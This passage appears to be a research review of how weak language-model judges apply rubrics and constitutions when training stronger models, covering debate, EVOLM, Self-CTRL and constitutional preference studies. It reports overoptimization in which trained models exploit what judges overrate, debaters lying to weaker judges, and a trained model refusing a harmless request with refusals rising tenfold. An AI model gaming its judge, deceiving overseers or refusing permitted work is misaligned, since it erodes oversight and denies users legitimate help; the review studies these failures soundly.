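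A student can outperform its supervisor because pretraining has already given it a good grasp of the task, which makes the intended concept easier to learn than mistakes with no pattern. Burns and colleagues warned that this advantage might disappear if future models could easily imitate their supervisors' errors. Default pull produces such errors, since "the longer reply wins" is simpler than almost any rubric. The experiments by Burns and colleagues did not test default pull, because the supervisors received no rubric and the labels followed ordinary ideas of what is true, ethical or preferable.

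*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) tested weak judges without training any model on their verdicts. In debate, two copies of a strong model argued for different answers to a question, and a weaker model decided which was right. In "consultancy", a single strong model argued to the judge for a randomly assigned answer. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. They were also clearly more accurate with debate than alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. On tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, the comparison with judging alone gave mixed results.

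Every question in that study had a correct answer, and the judge's only job was to find it, so the researchers wanted judges to follow their own view of what was correct. The study measured how well judges could tell correct answers from incorrect ones under persuasion. It did not test whether they would reward an answer they disliked because a rule required it.

A later analysis of where weak supervision fails examined four training pipelines on safety-related preference data and identified items on which the strong model was confidently wrong while the weak one was uncertain. Variance in the strong model was more closely associated with these failures than any other quantity compared. Tracking this variance would help with gaps in a supervisor's knowledge, but it might miss default pull altogether, because a judge that strongly prefers long replies may be confident when it rewards one against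 the rubric.

### A judge with 1.7 billion parameters

The most encouraging training result for small judges comes from Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLM*. They trained Qwen3-8B to write answers and also to write the rubrics for marking them, while a separate judge with fixed parameters gave the marks. Training alternated between the two tasks every 50 steps. To improve the rubrics, the researchers paired a current answer with one that the same model had written earlier in training, and assumed that the newer answer was better. A rubric earned a reward of

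0.7 × (score of newer answer − score of older answer) + 0.3 × (1 if correctly formatted, otherwise 0)

They repeated the whole procedure with Qwen3 judges of six sizes. The table shows how well each judge picked the better answer on two benchmarks, using the rubrics developed with that judge. The last column shows the trained model's average score on twelve benchmarks of mathematics, code, knowledge and other skills.

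| Judge | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 22.1% | 35.3% | 67.9% |
| 1.7B | 46.0% | 44.4% | 69.3% |
| 4B | 61.6% | 57.3% | 66.5% |
| 8B | 59.5% | 60.4% | 67.1% |
| 14B | 67.6% | 65.3% | 69.0% |
| 32B | 66.5% | 63.7% | 67.7% |

The judges' scores on RewardBench 2 vary widely, but the models trained with them perform almost equally well. The 1.7-billion-parameter judge produced the best model. The smallest judge did no better than guessing on the benchmark, where most questions offer one good answer and three worse ones, yet its model came third.

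The ranking of the trained models deserves little weight. It rests largely on two coding benchmarks, where the models trained with the 4B, 8B and 32B judges did poorly. On the other ten benchmarks, all six models average between 66.7% and 67.9%, with the one trained with the 32B judge slightly ahead. The comparison has no error bars. It also has no score for Qwen3-8B before training, so we can't tell whether the six judges were about equally effective or whether training with any of them had little effect.

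Li and colleagues have a good explanation for why a small judge might be enough. One of their questions is to find the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. Before training, Qwen3-8B wrote five equally weighted criteria, such as whether the answer correctly uses a method to find the maximum. After training, it put 80% of the weight on a single criterion that contained the answer, 144. A judge can then look for that number instead of following a proof. Across 100 prompts, the share of criteria with a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%, and the share that were just short labels fell from 21.9% to 0.3%.

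The design gives two reasons to doubt that this would hold if the rubrics opposed the judge's defaults. First, the method rewarded a rubric for making this particular judge prefer the newer answer, so a criterion the judge ignored would not widen the score gap and would tend to drop out. A company with an unusual rule can't let that rule change into one the judge happens to apply well. Second, the benchmarks reward conventional merits, such as correct mathematics and working code, so a judge that disregarded the rubric and followed its own preferences could still have helped the model improve.

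A proper test would take a fixed set of rubrics that go against the judges' defaults, train the same model with each judge, and use a program to count how often the trained model obeys the rule. The outcome would probably depend on how concrete the rule is. A judge can check "At most twelve words, including the figure 212" by matching the response against it, but can't check a rule about tone that way. Uyar's small judges almost always followed an answer key, even a false one, when matching words was enough.

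The same experiments also show that accuracy on a fixed set of answers can be a poor guide to training results. A conventional reward model scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2, far above any of the judges, yet the model trained with it was the worst, at 59.7%. Li and colleagues attribute this to overoptimization, in which a model learns to write answers that score well without being better. The label calculation omits this effect because it treats the answers as fixed. During training, the model keeps moving towards whatever the judge overrates, so even a default that rarely matters at the start could come to matter a lot.

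### Several judges applying the same rubrics

Each of those judges used its own rubrics, so their results mix the effect of the judge with that of the rubric's wording. *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 paper by Liu, Harrington and colleagues, keeps the rubrics fixed. It is unrelated to the earlier study of position bias with the same title. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical and scientific questions with five judges in turn: GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b. The judge read the whole rubric and gave each answer one overall score.

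On HealthBench, the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training. The gap between the best and worst judges was about half the gain from training with the best judge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores ranged from 0.345 to 0.406, averaged over five training runs per judge.

Training with a judge can change a model in unintended ways, such as making its answers longer. On a sample of HealthBench questions, answers averaged about 1,600 characters before training and between 3,000 and 4,700 afterwards, depending on the judge. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, 97% of answers reached the length limit, and the model scored lower than it had before training.

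Medical rubrics reward covering many points, so some of the extra length may be legitimate. But when the researchers added a length penalty to training with GPT-4o-mini, answers shrank from about 3,900 to 1,800 characters and the score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314, so much of the length was evidently unnecessary. If the rubric had asked for brevity, a developer would have done better to enforce it with a program than to rely on these judges.

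Averaging the scores of Gemini and DeepSeek gave a result between those of the two judges alone. When the researchers also dropped the roughly 5% of answers on which the two disagreed most, the result rose to 0.347, above that of any single judge. This method catches errors that only one judge makes, but if both prefer long replies despite the rubric, they agree and the error remains.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and the larger gpt-oss-20b, by using each to train a copy of Qwen3-1.7B. When the judges gave pass-or-fail verdicts on each criterion, the two trained models scored within 0.008 points of each other on all four test sets. When the judges gave ratings from 0 to 10, the model trained with gpt-oss-20b scored higher on all four, by 0.011 to 0.034 points. This suggests that the form of the verdict can determine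 whether a better judge leads to a better trained model, although the study didn't test weak supervision, since both judges were larger than the models they trained.

Ratings also made gpt-oss-20b less accurate, but the models trained with them were usually better. The training method compares eight answers to the same question and learns from the differences in their rewards. If all eight pass, there are no differences to learn from, and ratings produce fewer of these ties. Ties are also a risk with unusual rules, because a judge may fail every answer, as Bagaria and colleagues' judge often did with reversed criteria.

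Zhang and colleagues also gave their judges strict, neutral and lenient decision rules and counted unchanged verdicts as a sign of robustness. That makes sense for clear cases, but a judge that returns the same verdict on a borderline case under both strict and lenient rules may be ignoring the rules.

### Jurors with preferences of their own

None of these experiments checked whether the judges put their own preferences before the rubric. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Self-CTRL*, while developing a method to train Llama 3.1 8B to behave as it says it does. The model states a rule for a type of request, such as requests that involve discrimination, and separately answers a request of that type. A jury then decides whether the answer fits the rule. The jurors are eight copies of the model from before training, each prompted with a different moral outlook, from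 utilitarianism to an explicit rejection of it.

In an earlier design, the jurors estimated how likely an answer was under the stated rule, but their estimates varied too little to train on. Pres and colleagues also found it difficult to ensure that the jurors were applying the rule rather than their own preferences about whether an answer was good or safe. They add that using small models made the jury's verdicts noisier and that larger judges would probably help. They offer no measurements to support these remarks about development, and the jurors were as large as the model they supervised. Still, the remarks describe a failure of rule-following in a real training project, reported by researchers who had no stake in finding one.

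Their solution was to ask the easier question of whether the answer complies with the rule. Training the model's behaviour this way cut the success rate of attacks on a safety benchmark from 15% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. In one case, a user wanted a company policy that gave an AI assistant final control over product priorities. The trained model refused because the policy would concentrate power unfairly, but the rule it had stated, at least in the part the paper quotes, was about claims to be conscious or have emotions. All eight jurors accepted the refusal as compliant.

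That verdict is defensible, since a refusal can't break a rule against claiming consciousness. But the rule didn't call for a refusal, and the jury rewarded one that sounded principled. A second judge, meant to penalise refusals with no basis in the rule, ran on the same 8-billion-parameter model. Giving the jurors different moral outlooks offers limited protection here, because they all share the same parameters and probably many of the same defaults.

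### Constitutions and the judges that apply them

A constitution leaves more to the judge than a single criterion does, because its principles can conflict and seldom come with weights. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. They had language models derive principles from three collections of human choices between answers, then tested how well the principles reproduced choices the models hadn't seen. In one version, a language-model judge read all the principles and picked an answer. In the other, a model cast a separate vote under each principle, and the majority decided.

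Given the same principles, the judge and the majority vote chose the same answer only 73.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The judge matched the human choices in 64.5% of cases, and the majority vote matched them in 60.7%. The judge may have done better because it weighed the principles more sensibly, or because it filled gaps in them with its own preferences, which resemble those of the people who made the choices. If the second explanation is right, the judge would be less accurate under a constitution that opposes its preferences.

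Improving the principles left less for the judge to decide. Clifford and colleagues discarded principles that rarely applied or often pointed to the wrong answer, and rewrote borderline ones using examples where they had failed. Agreement between the majority vote and the judge rose to 78.4%, and their accuracy was nearly equal, at 64.6% for the vote and 65.5% for the judge. A developer who wants the text rather than the judge to set the priorities can therefore have the judge vote on one principle at a time, with little loss of accuracy. However, these principles were all derived from people's preferences, so they were unlikely to conflict with the judges' own.

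Different models can interpret the same principle differently. When two models both judged a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured 73.0% of the time. The comparable figure within one model was 80.5%, so roughly 20 of the 27 points of disagreement arise without any change of model, and the remaining 7 or so come from switching models. The effect of the rubrics from *EVOLM* also depended on the model using them. Compared with untrained rubrics, they raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 39.7% to 62.4% but lowered Mistral-7B's from 30.1% to 28.7%.

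A strong judge can at least be part of a process that teaches arbitrary rules. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, wrote constitutions that included a preference for six particular cheeses and for American companies over foreign ones. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on documents about a constitution, then on answers that followed it, and then used reinforcement learning with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The trained models almost always picked the listed cheese and the American company, which gpt-oss-20b had rarely done before training.

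The rules are arbitrary, easy to check, and contrary to what the model in training would normally choose. The judge accounts for only part of the result, because two other stages came before the one that used it. It was also more capable than the model it trained, and its own cheese preferences are unknown. Khursheed and colleagues did not repeat the last stage with a weaker judge, which would have been a useful test.

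### An absolute level of capability or a small enough gap

If weak judges fail on unusual rules, the reason might be that they fall below some absolute level of capability, or that the model they supervise is too far ahead of them. In the first case, a judge that is good enough today will still be good enough when it supervises a much stronger model, whereas in the second, every new generation of models needs a better judge.

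A researcher working on debate defended the first view in a forum comment. The researcher's team had found it very hard, using prompting alone, to get a weaker judge to take seriously the possibility that the debaters were lying to it. The judge often believed the dishonest debater despite clear evidence. A more capable judge mostly avoided this problem, so the researcher suspected that a judge needs some baseline ability to consider that what it has been told is false. The comment is an anecdote that gives no figures and doesn't describe the models, and the team had hardly tried fine-tuning the judge. Suspecting a liar is also different from applying a rule the judge would not have chosen, although both require it to set aside its first reading.

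*EVOLM* compares judges of different sizes, but it can't show whether a judge is limited by its own capability or by the gap between it and the model it supervises. The supervised model always had 8 billion parameters, so each increase in the judge's size also narrowed the gap. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test each of several judges on answers from several supervised models. If a judge fails on opposed pairs whichever model wrote the answers, its own capability is the limit, but if it fails only when a larger model wrote them, the gap matters.

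The distinction between rule-following and discrimination suggests that each view is right about a different failure. Whether a judge will reward the terse reply about boiling water when told to has little to do with who wrote it, so default pull should depend mainly on the judge. Discrimination depends on the answers, because a stronger model attempts harder problems and makes subtler mistakes, and the judge may no longer be able to identify the correct answer. A stronger model may also learn more quickly what the judge overrates. Even the absolute level a judge needs is unlikely to be a fixed number of parameters, given how much fine-tuning improved Jia and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter judge.

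### Checks before using a weak judge on an unusual rule

The first step is to find the judge's default preferences, as described earlier, and collect opposed pairs. The pairs should preferably come from answers written by the model the judge will supervise. Another language model shouldn't supply the correct verdicts, since it may share the judge's default.

Accuracy on these opposed pairs determines whether training can work, so the developer should report it separately from the overall average. With 100 opposed pairs, the judge has to get about 60% right before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 400 pairs, 55% is enough. A judge that barely passes still needs 25 to 100 times as many opposed labels as a perfect one, which may cost more than using a larger judge.

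If the judge fails, asking it about the property alone ("Which reply is shorter?") shows what to fix. If it gets these questions wrong, it needs more capability or a more concrete criterion, one that names the expected answer. If it gets them right, it could answer only the property questions while a program applies the rule. Another option is to fine-tune the judge on pairs that appear under opposite criteria.

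As a simple filter, the developer can also judge every pair with and without the criterion and train only on the pairs where the criterion reversed the verdict. For the invented judge with the strong default, the reversed verdicts would be 87.5% correct if half of all pairs were opposed. If only a tenth were opposed, most of the reversals would come from guesses on aligned pairs, and accuracy would fall to 44%. The filter therefore works only on data where a large share of the pairs are opposed.

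A short pilot before the full training run can show what the model learns from the judge's verdicts. The developer should test the pilot model on prompts where the rule and ordinary taste conflict, and track traits the judge is known to favour, such as length. As training proceeds, the developer also needs to replace the opposed pairs used to test the judge with new ones built from the model's latest answers, because a judge that handled the early answers correctly may fail on later ones.
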